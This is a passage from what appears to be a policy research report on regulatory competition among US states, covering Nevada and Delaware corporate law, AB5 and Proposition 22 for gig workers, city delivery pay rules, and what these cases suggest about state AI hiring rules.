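Nevada went further than most states in 2001, when it changed its law so that directors and officers owe damages to the company or its shareholders only if they breached their duties through intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, such as putting their own interests ahead of the company's.

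Barzuza reports that some Nevada legislators warned the bill would attract "scoundrels" and "sleazeballs." Opponents gave way after its backers promised to spend some of the new revenue on teachers' salaries. In 2003, the state raised the maximum annual tax on companies it chartered from $85 to $11,100. Nevada's share of listed companies chartered outside their home state rose from 5.56% in 2000 to 7.01% in 2003, then fell to 6.66% by 2008.

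Barzuza calls this market segmentation, serving a group of customers that the dominant seller neglects. Nevada's rule is so simple that companies don't need Delaware's expert judges to interpret it. Delaware could not easily copy the rule, because doing so might provoke Congress into regulating corporations itself and would damage the reputation that companies pay Delaware high fees for.

The companies that chose Nevada worried Barzuza because they had to correct their published accounts significantly more often than companies elsewhere, which suggests that some of them needed closer oversight. Yet investors did not value them less than companies chartered in states other than Delaware.

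Dammann (2013), in *How Lax Is Nevada Corporate Law?*, replied that Nevada was not unusually lax. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have adopted, lets a company give its directors nearly the same protection, and six other states let companies protect their officers too. If a state can adopt such a rule without trying to attract companies, competition may not be the cause. Dammann also doubted that Nevada would harm the 73,000 corporations based there for a few million dollars in fees.

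How permissive a state is depends on its courts as well as its statutes. Barzuza's *Nevada v. Delaware* describes a case in which two executives signed each other's pay contracts for ten years and raised their combined stake in the company from 5% to 50%. A trial court found that they had "milked" the company but dismissed the case because the shareholders hadn't alleged specific enough facts to show intentional wrongdoing. Nevada also denies shareholders access to board minutes, where they might have found such facts.

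Studies that Barzuza cites found that Nevada's amendments in 2001 and 2017 reduced the value of companies already incorporated there. Research by Ofer Eldar suggests that a Nevada charter may raise the value of the small companies that choose it. Both findings may be right, because Nevada applied its 2001 rule by default to companies that had chosen the state under the old law, and some of their shareholders might never have voted for that rule. Dammann considered this change of default the most significant part of Nevada's law.

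### Which laws firms prefer

Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, tried to measure which laws firms want. This is difficult because most firms never change their charter, and a firm that keeps its charter may like its state's law or may not have thought about it.

The model scores each state on how many of five kinds of anti-takeover statute it has and how far it protects directors and officers from liability. Anti-takeover statutes protect managers because a buyer who takes over a badly run company often replaces them. Each state also gets a fixed score for everything else, such as the quality of its courts.

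A firm chooses freely in the year it enters the data, usually when it goes public. In each later year it reconsiders with probability π, which is higher when another state's law suits it better. Its chance of staying where it is equals

(1 − π) + πP,

where P is the chance that it would pick the same state if it looked again. On average, π was about 1.2% a year. Take a firm with only a 30% chance of picking its current state again. Its chance of staying this year is still 0.988 + 0.012 × 0.3, or about 99.2%. A state can therefore charter many companies that would be happier elsewhere and lose hardly any of them in a given year.

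Eldar and Magnolfi applied the model to 8,769 listed firms from 1995 to 2013, excluding utilities and financial firms. Their data include 602 charter moves from one state to another, 399 to Delaware and 79 to Nevada. Firms of all sizes disliked anti-takeover statutes. Large firms with many institutional investors, such as pension funds, also disliked liability protection for officers, while small firms with few such investors liked it.

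Small firms account for most of Nevada's rise. The average Nevada company had $360 million in assets, compared with $2.04 billion for the average Delaware company. Institutions owned about 10% of the average Nevada company's shares, compared with 39% in Delaware.

The model can also predict what would have happened if a state had changed its law.

| Change in the law | Predicted result |
|---|---|
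| Delaware adopts four more anti-takeover statutes in 2006 | By 2013 it loses about 11% of its market share, worth $35–70 million a year in franchise tax |
| Delaware also adopts Nevada's liability protections | It keeps most of its market share by drawing firms from Nevada, but larger firms with more institutional investors leave |
| Nevada copies Delaware's statutes | Nevada loses market share |

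Delaware therefore had good reason to keep a law that large investors liked, and Nevada succeeded only by offering a different law from Delaware's. This supports Winter's and Romano's accounts for large firms, and Barzuza's account of a separate market for small ones.

To check the model, Eldar and Magnolfi fitted it to data up to 2008 and predicted shares for 2013 of 62.2% for Delaware and 8.4% for Nevada. The actual shares were 62.8% and 9.8%. The predictions in the table are less certain, because Delaware never made those changes. The data also ends before several founders of large technology companies began moving their charters out of Delaware.

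### The departures since 2024

In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk advised people never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June.

Bainbridge (2024), in *DExit Drivers*, found only 71 completed or pending corporate departures from Delaware between 2012 and 2024. He thought most of the companies' stated reasons were implausible. The most plausible, in his view, was that directors, managers and controlling shareholders wanted more protection from lawsuits.

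Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* tracks listed companies worth at least $250 million. Between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, 33 of them left Delaware and five moved there, a net loss of 28 (the consultancy gives 27). At the end of June 2026, stock exchanges listed 3,579 US-based companies of that size. Delaware charters more than half of all listed companies, so it probably lost fewer than 2% of its large ones in two and a half years.

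The companies that left were unusual. Of the 12 that left in the first half of 2026, six had a single shareholder with more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell held 78% at his company, enough to approve the move by himself. The vote can be close when no shareholder has that much power. At FirstCash, a consumer finance company whose largest shareholder held 11%, the move to Texas won 54%. At the aircraft maker Archer Aviation, a proposal to move to Texas got 31% and failed.

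ExxonMobil's move to Texas in July 2026 may matter more, because its largest shareholder, Vanguard, held only 9% of the votes. Exxon left New Jersey, not Delaware, so it isn't one of the 33. If more companies without a dominant shareholder leave Delaware, it will be harder to attribute the departures to founders protecting themselves.

Companies going public can choose where to incorporate without having to leave another state. Of those worth over $250 million, 77% were incorporated in Delaware in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. But measured by value, Delaware's share in early 2026 was only 7%, because SpaceX chose Texas and went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

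Delaware's share of revenue lost was much smaller than that 7%, because the state caps its franchise tax. The maximum was $180,000 a year when Eldar and Magnolfi did their calculations. At that rate, all 33 departures would cost the state about $6 million a year, or 1% of the $606 million it collected in 2013. SpaceX's choice matters more as an example other founders might follow than for the lost revenue.

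Foley & Lardner, whose partners worked on Texas's new corporate law, puts Delaware's share of 2025 stock market debuts at 62% and Nevada's at 17%. The firm appears to count small companies, which Analysis Group leaves out. If so, its figure for Delaware, which is lower than Analysis Group's, fits the evidence that Nevada appeals mainly to small companies.

### How Delaware responded

Delaware's legislators passed Senate Bill 21 in March 2025, within six weeks of its introduction and before they knew whether more companies would leave. The governor signed it that month.

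SB 21 concerns deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, such as when a founder sells the company another business he owns. Judges can require the people behind such a deal to show that it was entirely fair. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) explains that court decisions such as *Match Group* had expanded this review and made companies uncertain.

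The act creates safe harbors, which are steps that protect a deal from such a challenge. One is approval by directors with no stake in the deal. The act also limits the internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that the safe harbors also cover past deals, unless a case was pending by February 17, 2025, the day legislators introduced the bill.

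Shareholders challenged the act in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on February 27, 2026. The court held that the safe harbors did not unconstitutionally take power from the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that had already arisen (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*).

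Barzuza sees a race to the bottom, now led by Nevada. Delaware has made its corporate law more like Nevada's, and Texas lets companies adopt a version of Nevada's liability shield. Nevada has since extended its shield to controlling shareholders. Defenders of Delaware's act say it made the state's law predictable again.

The timing supports Barzuza's view that competition drove the change. Delaware acted after prominent companies had left, and the change helped controlling shareholders, who can most easily take a company elsewhere. The effect on other shareholders is less clear, because it depends on whether the old review mostly stopped bad deals or discouraged good ones.

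Eldar and Magnolfi's results would have suggested the opposite pressure, to keep a law that investors like. But their model doesn't measure how strictly judges review a controlling shareholder's deals. It also describes a period when Delaware's large companies worried more about investors than about losing a founder's goodwill.

SB 21 has not stopped the departures. Twelve of the 33 came in the first half of 2026, which is only a fifth of the period counted. Foley & Lardner attributes the continued departures partly to Delaware's franchise tax and the cost of shareholder lawsuits, neither of which the act removed. More companies might have left without the act, and Delaware's share of new listings did recover.

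Delaware judges still review founders' plans closely. In October 2026, the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve two founders' voting control of Cloudflare, an internet company. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, the court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee that approved the plan had acted to appease the founders. Days later, the trading firm Virtu Financial announced a move to Texas, according to Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld's column *Delaware's federal court forced litigation funders into the open* (2026). Virtu had its own reason to leave, since the judge in the Cloudflare case had refused to dismiss a case involving Virtu.

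Texas may not stay as friendly to management as these companies hoped. In the November 2026 election, voters replaced all three judges on the court that hears appeals from the state's business courts, and the new governor will choose the business court judges in 2028. Texas also earns almost nothing from charters, so, as Newsday points out, it lacks Delaware's financial reason to keep companies happy.

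### What carries over to AI rules

A company can choose which state's corporate law governs it by changing where it is incorporated, but most AI rules depend on where the worker or job is. Firms should therefore move even less often to avoid AI rules than they do to change corporate law. Very few large companies have left Delaware, even though a new charter costs little and may protect a founder's control or a multibillion-dollar pay package. An employer that wants to avoid a state's AI rule usually has to move jobs or turn people away, and the penalties it avoids are small. This prediction could be wrong if states passed AI rules that cost employers much more.

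The charter evidence also suggests that a law has more influence on where companies start than on whether they later move, because companies rarely reconsider their state once they have settled in it. An effect of AI laws would probably appear first in where new vendors open and where growing employers put their next office, so researchers should pay particular attention to those choices. If they look only at existing companies, they could miss a real effect for years.

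States also have different incentives when they regulate AI than when they charter companies. Delaware collects fees from the companies it charters, while a state with lax AI rules gains only if employers or vendors bring work and taxable business. No state depends on AI companies' choice of law as heavily as Delaware depends on charters, so legislators have less reason to worry about a few departures. However, an office full of well-paid engineers is worth far more to a state than a charter fee, so Kahan and Kamar's finding that most states barely compete for charters is weak evidence that they won't compete for AI jobs.

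Winter's defense of competition does not work well for AI. Investors can look up a company's governance law before they buy shares and offer less if they dislike it, but job applicants rarely see the software that scores them. If it wrongly rejects them, they bear the loss, and the employer's share price may not change. A tool with a bad reputation could drive away some good applicants, but people would first have to find out about the tool.

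Barzuza's worry about which firms choose lax law is more relevant. An employer has more reason to assign a remote job to its Newark office if its hiring software would do badly in New York City's bias audit. Researchers who compared tools inside and outside the city might then mistake a difference between employers for an effect of the law.

Where a company is incorporated could still affect workplace AI indirectly, through its directors' liability. Suppose directors ignore warnings that the company's hiring software discriminates, and the company later pays a large settlement. Shareholders might sue the directors for the loss. Under Delaware law, consciously disregarding their duties is a breach of good faith, and a company can't excuse its directors for it in advance. In Nevada, shareholders would have to show intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, without access to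 the board's minutes. Rejected applicants would have the same claims against the company in both states, but the directors of a Nevada company would have less reason to fear having to pay damages themselves.

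## What gig-worker classification shows about moving, leaving and rewriting the rule

California's Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), in force since January 2020, is a closer test than corporate charters because it made the work itself more expensive. It made many firms treat independent contractors as employees. Standard benefits and protections usually account for 20% of an employee's cost, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 22* (2020). A notice about hiring software costs far less, so if firms rarely moved work to avoid AB5, they are unlikely to move it to avoid most state AI rules.

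Firms responded differently depending on whether the work could be done elsewhere. Companies that hired freelancers online could have replaced Californians with people in other states, but there is little sign that many did. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms couldn't move their work, because a passenger in Austin needs a driver in Austin. These platforms threatened to leave, occasionally left, and often got the rule changed.

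### The ABC test

California employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, paid sick days, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. Contractors get almost none of this. For decades the state's courts told the two apart by weighing 14 factors. In 2018 the California Supreme Court replaced that approach, for some purposes, with a stricter one called the ABC test. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring firm proves three things, which Justice Liu (2024), in *Castellanos v. State of California*, quotes from the earlier decision. In plainer words, they are:

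- A: The worker is free from the firm's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: The work is outside the usual course of the firm's business.
- C: The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Part B is usually the hardest to satisfy. A magazine can hire a plumber as a contractor, but not a freelance writer, because publishing articles is its business. A delivery company has the same problem with its drivers.

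AB5 wrote the test into statute and extended it to nearly all occupations. A firm that deliberately misclassifies a worker risks a penalty of $5,000 to $25,000, compared with $500 for a violation of SB 947. But the original act exempted 57 occupations and industries, including doctors and lawyers, and the legislature exempted another 52 in September 2020, according to *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024). Writers and translators, who can work for clients anywhere, were in the second group, so the strict test applied to them for less than nine months.

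### Freelancers who could work from anywhere

Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and design. A client who wanted to avoid AB5 could have picked someone in another state. In *When Gig Workers No Longer Gig*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the site's records to study how Californian freelancers fared. They have since revised the paper for *Information Systems Research*.

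The University of Florida's *Gig worker protection law boosted overall earnings but dropped hourly pay* reports on a study of about 41,000 freelancers and nearly 400,000 monthly work records. The researchers compared the change in Californians' earnings after January 2020 with the change for freelancers elsewhere (difference-in-differences). Californians' monthly earnings rose by about 8% relative to the others, while their hourly pay fell by 1.6%, so they must have worked roughly 10% more hours.

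According to the revised abstract on Lin's university page, this happened because of how clients search for workers. The extra cost of hiring a Californian may have put off some clients, but many cared more about finding the right person, so they kept hiring Californians and offered them less per hour. The freelancers then worked longer hours to maintain their income and qualify for benefits.

The *Online Appendix for When Gig Workers No Longer Gig* also checks directly whether clients turned to other states. For 79,445 employers, it reports the share of each month's hires who were Californians, before and after AB5 took effect. The estimated change was a rise of 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.9. If Californians had made up a tenth of hires, a 0.3-point fall would mean losing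 only about 3% of them.

That result is not strong evidence against relocation, because the test has no control group and only compares the same employers before and after January 2020. The pandemic began two months later and pushed much work online. If it also made Californians easier to hire, because many had lost other work, it could have hidden a shift toward other states. The test also cannot detect clients who stopped using Upwork altogether.

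The pandemic is less of a problem for the earnings result, which has a comparison group. In a smaller sample of 1,017 closely matched freelancers, the Californians' gain appeared in January 2020, before the first lockdowns. But the gain in that sample was about a third rather than 8%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on which freelancers the researchers compare.

More fundamentally, Palagashvili and colleagues doubt that AB5 applied to many of these freelancers, because a Californian's client may be in another state and the law was aimed at businesses' use of contractors, not at hiring between individuals. Wang and colleagues reply in the appendix that a remote programmer with deadlines and detailed instructions can be under as much control as an employee working from home. They add that Upwork warns its investors about misclassification and sells clients a payroll service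 to reduce the risk. These are good reasons to expect some clients to comply, but they don't show how many did. If many clients ignored AB5, the steady share of Californian hires is weaker evidence, because those clients had no reason to avoid Californians.

Some companies did drop Californians. Vox Media ended about 200 part-time freelance jobs, citing AB5. Palagashvili and Bjoerkheim (2024), in *The ABCs of “ABC” Tests*, mention anecdotal reports of other businesses that replaced their California contractors with people elsewhere. Similarly, some employers turned away Coloradans to avoid a pay-disclosure law. The Upwork figures suggest that dropping Californians wasn't the typical response to AB5, at least among clients who kept hiring on the site.

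### Employment in all the affected occupations

The most negative estimates of AB5's effects come from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which Reason's *California's Attack on Gig Work Predictably Drove Workers Out of Jobs* describes as a free-market think tank. Palagashvili and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey, from 2011 to September 2023. They excluded exempt occupations and compared California with 15 states and the District of Columbia, which all kept a looser test throughout.

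After AB5, self-employment in the affected occupations fell by 10.5% relative to the comparison states, and total employment fell by 4.4%. The researchers found no consistent rise in employee jobs, where reclassified contractors should have appeared. They warn that the survey wasn't designed to measure single occupations within a state, and that California and the comparison states weren't always on parallel trends before the law. They therefore present the results as associations, not proof that AB5 caused the losses.

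The survey counts only people's main jobs, so it misses freelancing on the side. This may explain part of the disagreement with the Upwork study, because some people could have lost their main freelance work while others did more on Upwork.

Palagashvili and colleagues also split the occupations into four groups by how common self-employment had been in 2018. If AB5 caused the losses, they should be largest where self-employment was most common.

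| Self-employment in 2018 | Total employment | Employee jobs | Self-employment after AB5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of occupations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Second quarter | −10.6% | −11.5% | −6.7% |
| Third quarter | −7.3% | −5.6% | −27.9% |
| Highest quarter | No clear change | +10.2% | −17.7% |

The bottom row is close to what AB5's supporters wanted, with fewer contractors, more employees and no clear loss of work overall. The second row is harder to explain. Occupations with relatively few self-employed workers lost more than a tenth of their employee jobs, though AB5 didn't restrict the hiring of employees. The pandemic is an obvious possible explanation because it hit some occupations and states much harder than others, but the main results held when the researchers left out its first year or two.

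Heidi Shierholz, president of the labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute, made a similar criticism, telling Bloomberg that there was "really no story where traditional employment would fall." The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Study Finds that Outlawing Work Reduces Employment* offers one, in which a company that can't use contractors may do less business and so need fewer employees. This could happen at a small theater that depends on freelance performers, but it would have to be very common to produce losses on this scale.

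A later Mercatus study covers nine states with ABC tests, some much older than California's, using data from 1990 to 2024. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) preview the results in *The Impact of ABC Tests on Labor Markets*. They report that total employment fell by 4.79%, self-employment by 6.43% and employee jobs by 4.73%. They describe these effects as causal, but they had not yet published the full study. An earlier version of the estimates, which Palagashvili and Bjoerkheim presented to a Minnesota task force, showed a 5.31% fall in employee jobs and no statistically significant long-run change in self-employment.

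It is hard to believe that a law about contractors caused these declines. If 90 of every 100 workers are employees and 10 are self-employed, a 4.73% fall in employees removes about 4.3 people, while a 6.43% fall in the self-employed removes about 0.6. The ABC test would have eliminated about seven employee jobs for every contractor it put out of work. It seems more likely that these states differed from the others in some way the study didn't capture.

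If firms do move work out of California, all of these comparisons can also overstate the state's losses, because the jobs it loses are added to the states it is compared with. Suppose California and Texas each have 1,000 jobs in an occupation, and AB5 moves 20 of them from California to Texas. California loses 2% of its jobs and Texas gains 2%. A researcher who uses Texas to estimate what would have happened in California without AB5 would report a 4% loss, twice the real one, even though the country as a whole has lost no jobs. The error is smaller if the jobs scatter across many states. If the 20 jobs were split equally among ten states with 1,000 such jobs each, each state would gain 0.2% and the estimated loss would be 2.2%.

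We therefore can't tell from the Mercatus figures whether jobs moved or vanished. Palagashvili and Bjoerkheim list both as possible explanations and say they tested neither. To separate the two, researchers would need to track where individual firms hired after dropping Californians, as the Upwork study tried to do.

### Leaving Austin

A ride-hailing company that leaves a place gives up its customers there. Uber and Lyft did this in Austin, Texas, after the city required them to check drivers' fingerprints against criminal records. The companies said fingerprinting added cost and slowed driver hiring. They spent about $9 million on a ballot measure to replace the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). According to Planetizen, 56% of voters rejected the measure in May 2016, and both companies suspended service the next morning.

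The city kept its rule. Several local companies started up or expanded to fill the gap, and they fingerprinted their drivers. But within hours of the vote, Republican state legislators announced plans for a statewide law. The law requires ordinary background checks without fingerprints and puts the state in charge of regulating the industry. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in May 2017, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day.

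The companies could have complied with Austin's rule. Fortune (2016) reported that both already met fingerprinting requirements in New York City, their biggest American market, and Uber stayed in Houston under a similar rule. Market size probably explains part of why they treated Austin differently, as Bradford's account of the Brussels Effect would suggest. Leaving Austin cost the companies little and could discourage other cities from copying its rule.

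Austin kept its rule until the state took away its power to have one, and no other city gained the rides that Austin lost, so this wasn't a race to the bottom between cities. Uber had used state governments this way since its early years. Route Fifty's *Drivers score win against Uber and Lyft in Minnesota* (2024) quotes a researcher who says the company sought state laws to override city taxi rules after it launched in 2011. By 2017 more than 40 states had statewide rules for ride-hailing.

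### How a threat lowered Minnesota's pay floor

In Minnesota, Uber and Lyft only had to threaten to leave. In August 2023 the Minneapolis city council passed a minimum pay rate for drivers. Fortune (2023) reported that Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and instead made a deal with Uber that guaranteed its drivers the city's $15 minimum wage and at least $5 a trip but did not cover Lyft's drivers. In March 2024 the council adopted a rate over Frey's veto, and Uber and Lyft said they would leave the whole state, not just Minneapolis.

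State legislators, led by Democrats, then looked for a compromise. On May 6 they announced a lower rate, and the companies again said they would leave. Some legislators thought this was a bluff, because both companies already operated in places with rates as high or higher, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis rideshare ordinance recalled by council after Legislature passes proposal*. The legislature cut the rate again anyway. The final law also overrode the city's ordinance, a change the companies "sorely wanted," according to Axios' *What's in the deal that got Uber to stay* (2024).

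The table shows what drivers would earn under each version for two 15-minute trips, a fast one of 10 miles and a slow one of 3 miles. The last row is the rate that a study for the state's labor department found would give drivers the equivalent of Minneapolis's minimum wage of $15.57 an hour after expenses, as reported in *Uber and Lyft make it official* (Ahmed, 2024).

| Version | Per mile | Per minute | 10-mile trip | 3-mile trip |
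|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis council, March | $1.40 | $0.51 | $21.65 | $11.85 |
| Legislators' offer, May 6 | $1.27 | $0.49 | $20.05 | $11.16 |
| Final state law | $1.28 | $0.31 | $17.45 | $8.49 |
| Rate in the state's study | $0.89 | $0.49 | $16.25 | $10.02 |

On the longer trip, the council's rate was about a third higher than the study's, so the companies could reasonably argue that it was more than the city needed to reach its own goal. But the second threat led legislators to cut their offer by 18 cents a minute and add only a cent a mile. The per-minute rate matters most in slow traffic, and on trips that average less than about 28 miles an hour, the final law pays less than the study's rate. The study's rate was meant to reach the target across all of a driver's trips, so low pay for one slow trip doesn't show that the law fell short overall. It does suggest that the compromise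 was worse for drivers who work mostly downtown than for those who drive people to the airport.

Drivers still gained from the law. Legislators said it would raise drivers' pay by 20%, and it applied to the whole state, where half of the drivers outside the Twin Cities had been earning $8.12 an hour or less after expenses. Robin Wonsley, who wrote the Minneapolis ordinance, accused the governor of giving in to the companies' demand for preemption, but also said there would have been no state law without the city's. Both claims can be true, because the city's rule pushed the state to act and the companies' threat lowered the rate.

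We can't tell whether the companies would have left. They had left Austin, which made the threat more believable, but leaving all of Minnesota would have cost them much more.

### Proposition 22

AB5 was a state law, so the companies couldn't ask a state legislature to override it as they had in Texas, and they turned to the voters instead. When AB5 took effect, Uber, Lyft and the delivery platforms kept treating their drivers as contractors and argued that the test didn't make the drivers employees. The state's attorney general sued, and in October 2020 an appeals court ordered Uber and Lyft to stop misclassifying drivers. The companies had warned that they might stop operating in California if they lost.

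The companies never had to choose, because in November 2020 58.6% of voters approved Proposition 22, which makes app-based drivers contractors as long as the company lets them choose their hours, refuse jobs, work for competitors and hold other jobs. The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, CalMatters (2024) reported, or about $200 for each of the state's more than one million gig workers. If benefits are 20% of an employee's cost, they add $200 to every $800 of pay, so the campaign would pay for itself once the average worker had earned about $800. This assumes that the companies would have kept as many drivers and paid them the same, which they said they couldn't. Even so, a firm with that much at stake has good reason to pay for a campaign before it considers leaving a state as large as California.

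The measure gave drivers some benefits in return. Companies must pay at least 120% of the local minimum wage, contribute to health insurance for people who drive enough hours, and cover medical costs and some lost income after accidents at work. But the pay guarantee excludes time spent waiting for a job, which the Legislative Analyst's Office put at about a third of drivers' working time. At the state's $13 minimum wage, the guarantee came to $15.60 for an hour with a passenger or an order, or roughly $10.40 an hour once waiting time is included. The Office thought most drivers were already making between $11 and $16 an hour after waiting time and expenses, so the guarantee may rarely have raised pay.

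Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley calculated that Proposition 22's pay guarantee was worth only $5.64 an hour, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Comparing worker rights under AB5 and Proposition 22*. An industry coalition told CalMatters that drivers earned an average of $34.46 per "active hour" in 2022, including tips. A study by National Equity Atlas and others found average earnings as low as $6.20 an hour in 2021. Most of the gap comes from whether the calculations count waiting time and subtract drivers' own costs.

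Proposition 22 also limits the rules cities can add, and it is very hard to amend. The legislature can change it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house, and only in ways that further the measure's purposes. No change to the section that makes drivers contractors counts as furthering those purposes, so legislators would need voters' approval to change it.

In July 2024, the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld that section in *Castellanos v. State of California*. Drivers and a union had argued that only the legislature could decide who gets workers' compensation, but Justice Liu wrote that voters could legislate on it too. The court did not decide whether the limits on amendment unlawfully restrict the legislature's power over workers' compensation, so a later case could still weaken the measure. The companies still faced claims for the months before the measure took effect, when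 AB5 applied to them. The Markup's *California Uber and Lyft Drivers Could Get Back Pay* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of drivers might be owed money.

### What platforms did when they stayed

New York City and Seattle left delivery workers as contractors but set minimum pay for them. The platforms stayed in both cities and adjusted their apps.

In December 2023, New York City began enforcing an hourly minimum pay rate for couriers, designed to reduce the time they spend waiting. This gave platforms a reason to limit how many couriers could be logged in at once. According to *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026), a report by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, platforms capped the number of active couriers, and Uber Eats at one point had more than 27,000 people on its waiting list for the city. An Uber manager told Streetsblog NYC (2024) that the city had predicted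 this. The city's worker protection department denied that there were mass lockouts but acknowledged that some apps had started scheduling couriers for shifts.

Base pay for couriers who could get work about tripled, from $7.08 an hour in early 2022 to $21.04 in the spring of 2025. Both the Chamber of Progress and its critics accept that figure. The Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, a reply to an industry report, agrees that fewer people now make deliveries but treats the lost access as largely surplus, because couriers used to spend so much time unpaid. That is a fair description of the market as a whole, but someone on the waiting list who used to deliver for a few hours on weekends has still lost that work.

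In the week the rule took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved tipping to a screen that customers saw only after delivery. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection estimated that this cost couriers $550 million. The city passed laws against the practice and has enforced them since January 2026. By July, couriers were earning $27.32 an hour with tips, up from $10.48 in December 2023, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*.

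Customers paid part of the cost, with average fees rising from $4.05 to $6.98 per delivery, according to the Chamber of Progress. Weekly orders still grew by 700,000, or about 27%, between December 2023 and mid-2026, although the industry had warned that higher prices would drive customers away. There is no comparison city, so we can't know how much faster orders might have grown without the rule.

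Seattle's results were very different, and the evidence is better. Since January 2024 the city has set minimum pay for each delivery, based on time and distance. *Delivering Higher Pay* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) used records covering several apps to compare people who had been delivering in Seattle with those working elsewhere in Washington. According to Hoodline's *Seattle's Big Delivery Pay Hike Vanishes Before Drivers See It* (2026), the data include about 2.8 million deliveries by nearly 6,000 workers, and average base pay per delivery rose from about $5 to more than $12. Yet monthly earnings did not change for the drivers who had relied most on delivery work.

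Lower tips offset part of the increase, and these drivers also made fewer deliveries, though they spent no less time on the apps. They spent more of that time waiting, about five minutes longer between jobs according to the NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*, and drove farther to reach the next pickup. An and colleagues think that higher pay per delivery attracted new drivers, leaving fewer orders for each driver.

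Suppose that before the new rule, a delivery paid $5 plus a $5 tip, and a driver made two an hour, for $20. The rule raises base pay to $12 and tips fall to $3, so each delivery pays $15, and a driver making two an hour would earn $30. But anyone can sign up, and people keep joining until each driver gets only four deliveries every three hours, which pays $20 an hour again.

Falling demand probably made this worse. Reason (2025) reports that Uber Eats' orders in Seattle dropped by 30% in the first weeks, but that figure covers a very short period and comes from a company that opposed the law. Within months, some council members considered weakening the rule, but the council hadn't done so by the end of 2025.

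A platform in Seattle pays nothing extra when another driver logs in and waits, so it has no reason to turn anyone away. Under New York's hourly rule, idle couriers cost platforms money, so platforms restricted access, and the remaining couriers kept their raise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presented the Seattle study as another case of government intervention backfiring, but the comparison with New York suggests a narrower lesson about how the rule was designed. The cities also differ in other ways, including how much people order, so the rule's design may not explain all of the difference.

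In both cities the platforms complied only locally, as would be expected since they can easily vary pay by city. Couriers in Newark, for example, got neither New York's higher pay nor its waiting list.

### Whether AB5 or Proposition 22 spread

Versions of the ABC test existed long before AB5. Palagashvili and colleagues count 27 states that use one, though no other state applies it as broadly as California. Legislators introduced proposals similar to AB5 in New Jersey and New York in November 2019 and in Oregon in January 2021, but Wang and colleagues write in their appendix that California is still the only state to have passed such a law.

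New Jersey came closest in 2025, when its labor department proposed a stricter reading of the state's existing test. In many states, a firm can satisfy part B by showing that the work happens away from its places of business. The Garden State Initiative (2025), which opposed the proposal, explains that the new rule would count a client's home or the worker's own vehicle as one of those places. A driver would then find it much harder to qualify as a contractor.

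The bargain in Proposition 22, in which drivers stay contractors but get minimum pay and some benefits, has spread further. A Washington state law closely resembles it, and Uber and Lyft agreed to similar terms in a 2024 settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, according to Engadget's *California Supreme Court upholds classification of gig workers as independent contractors*. New York's attorney general settled with the two companies over minimum pay in November 2023, and Minnesota's pay law followed six months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Set for Pay Raise After Minnesota Bill Passes* (2024).

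The companies spread the bargain themselves by lobbying for it and accepting it in settlements. Competition between states for business doesn't explain the spread, since Washington couldn't take rides from California by offering drivers less. The firms in Bradford's account lobby for the strict rule they already follow, but these companies had defeated the strict rule and promoted the milder one they had written to replace it.

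Whether this counts as weakening depends on the starting point. California's drivers lost the employee status that AB5 would have given them. Drivers in Washington and Minnesota had been contractors with no pay guarantee under state law, so the bargain improved their position.

Since then, two states have gone beyond the bargain without making drivers employees. Massachusetts voters approved a measure in November 2024 that lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and negotiate with the companies, and California passed a law with the same aim in 2025. Proposition 22 was originally an obstacle to such a law. The appeals court that upheld most of Proposition 22 in 2023 struck down two of its limits on later legislation, which left collective bargaining possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Supreme Court to hear arguments on Uber, Lyft-backed Prop. 22* (2024).

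Contractor status also keeps drivers outside SB 947's limits on dismissal by software. Proposition 22 prevents California's legislators from bringing app-based drivers under the act by reclassifying them, so legislators would have to write protections that cover contractors directly, as the state's privacy rules do.

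## Whether firms exclude a strict state, comply separately or comply everywhere

The best measurements of how employers react to one state's hiring rule come from Colorado, which has required employers to include pay and benefits in job advertisements since January 2021. Like an AI notice, this gives applicants information and costs little to print. But many employers would rather hide what they pay, so they have more reason to avoid this requirement than most AI notice requirements. A few employers closed their remote jobs to Coloradans. Most Colorado advertisements soon included pay, while advertisements in other states hardly changed.

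There is less evidence on AI rules themselves. Researchers have closely studied only New York City's audit law, which employers can avoid so easily that they have no need to move.

### Remote jobs closed to Coloradans

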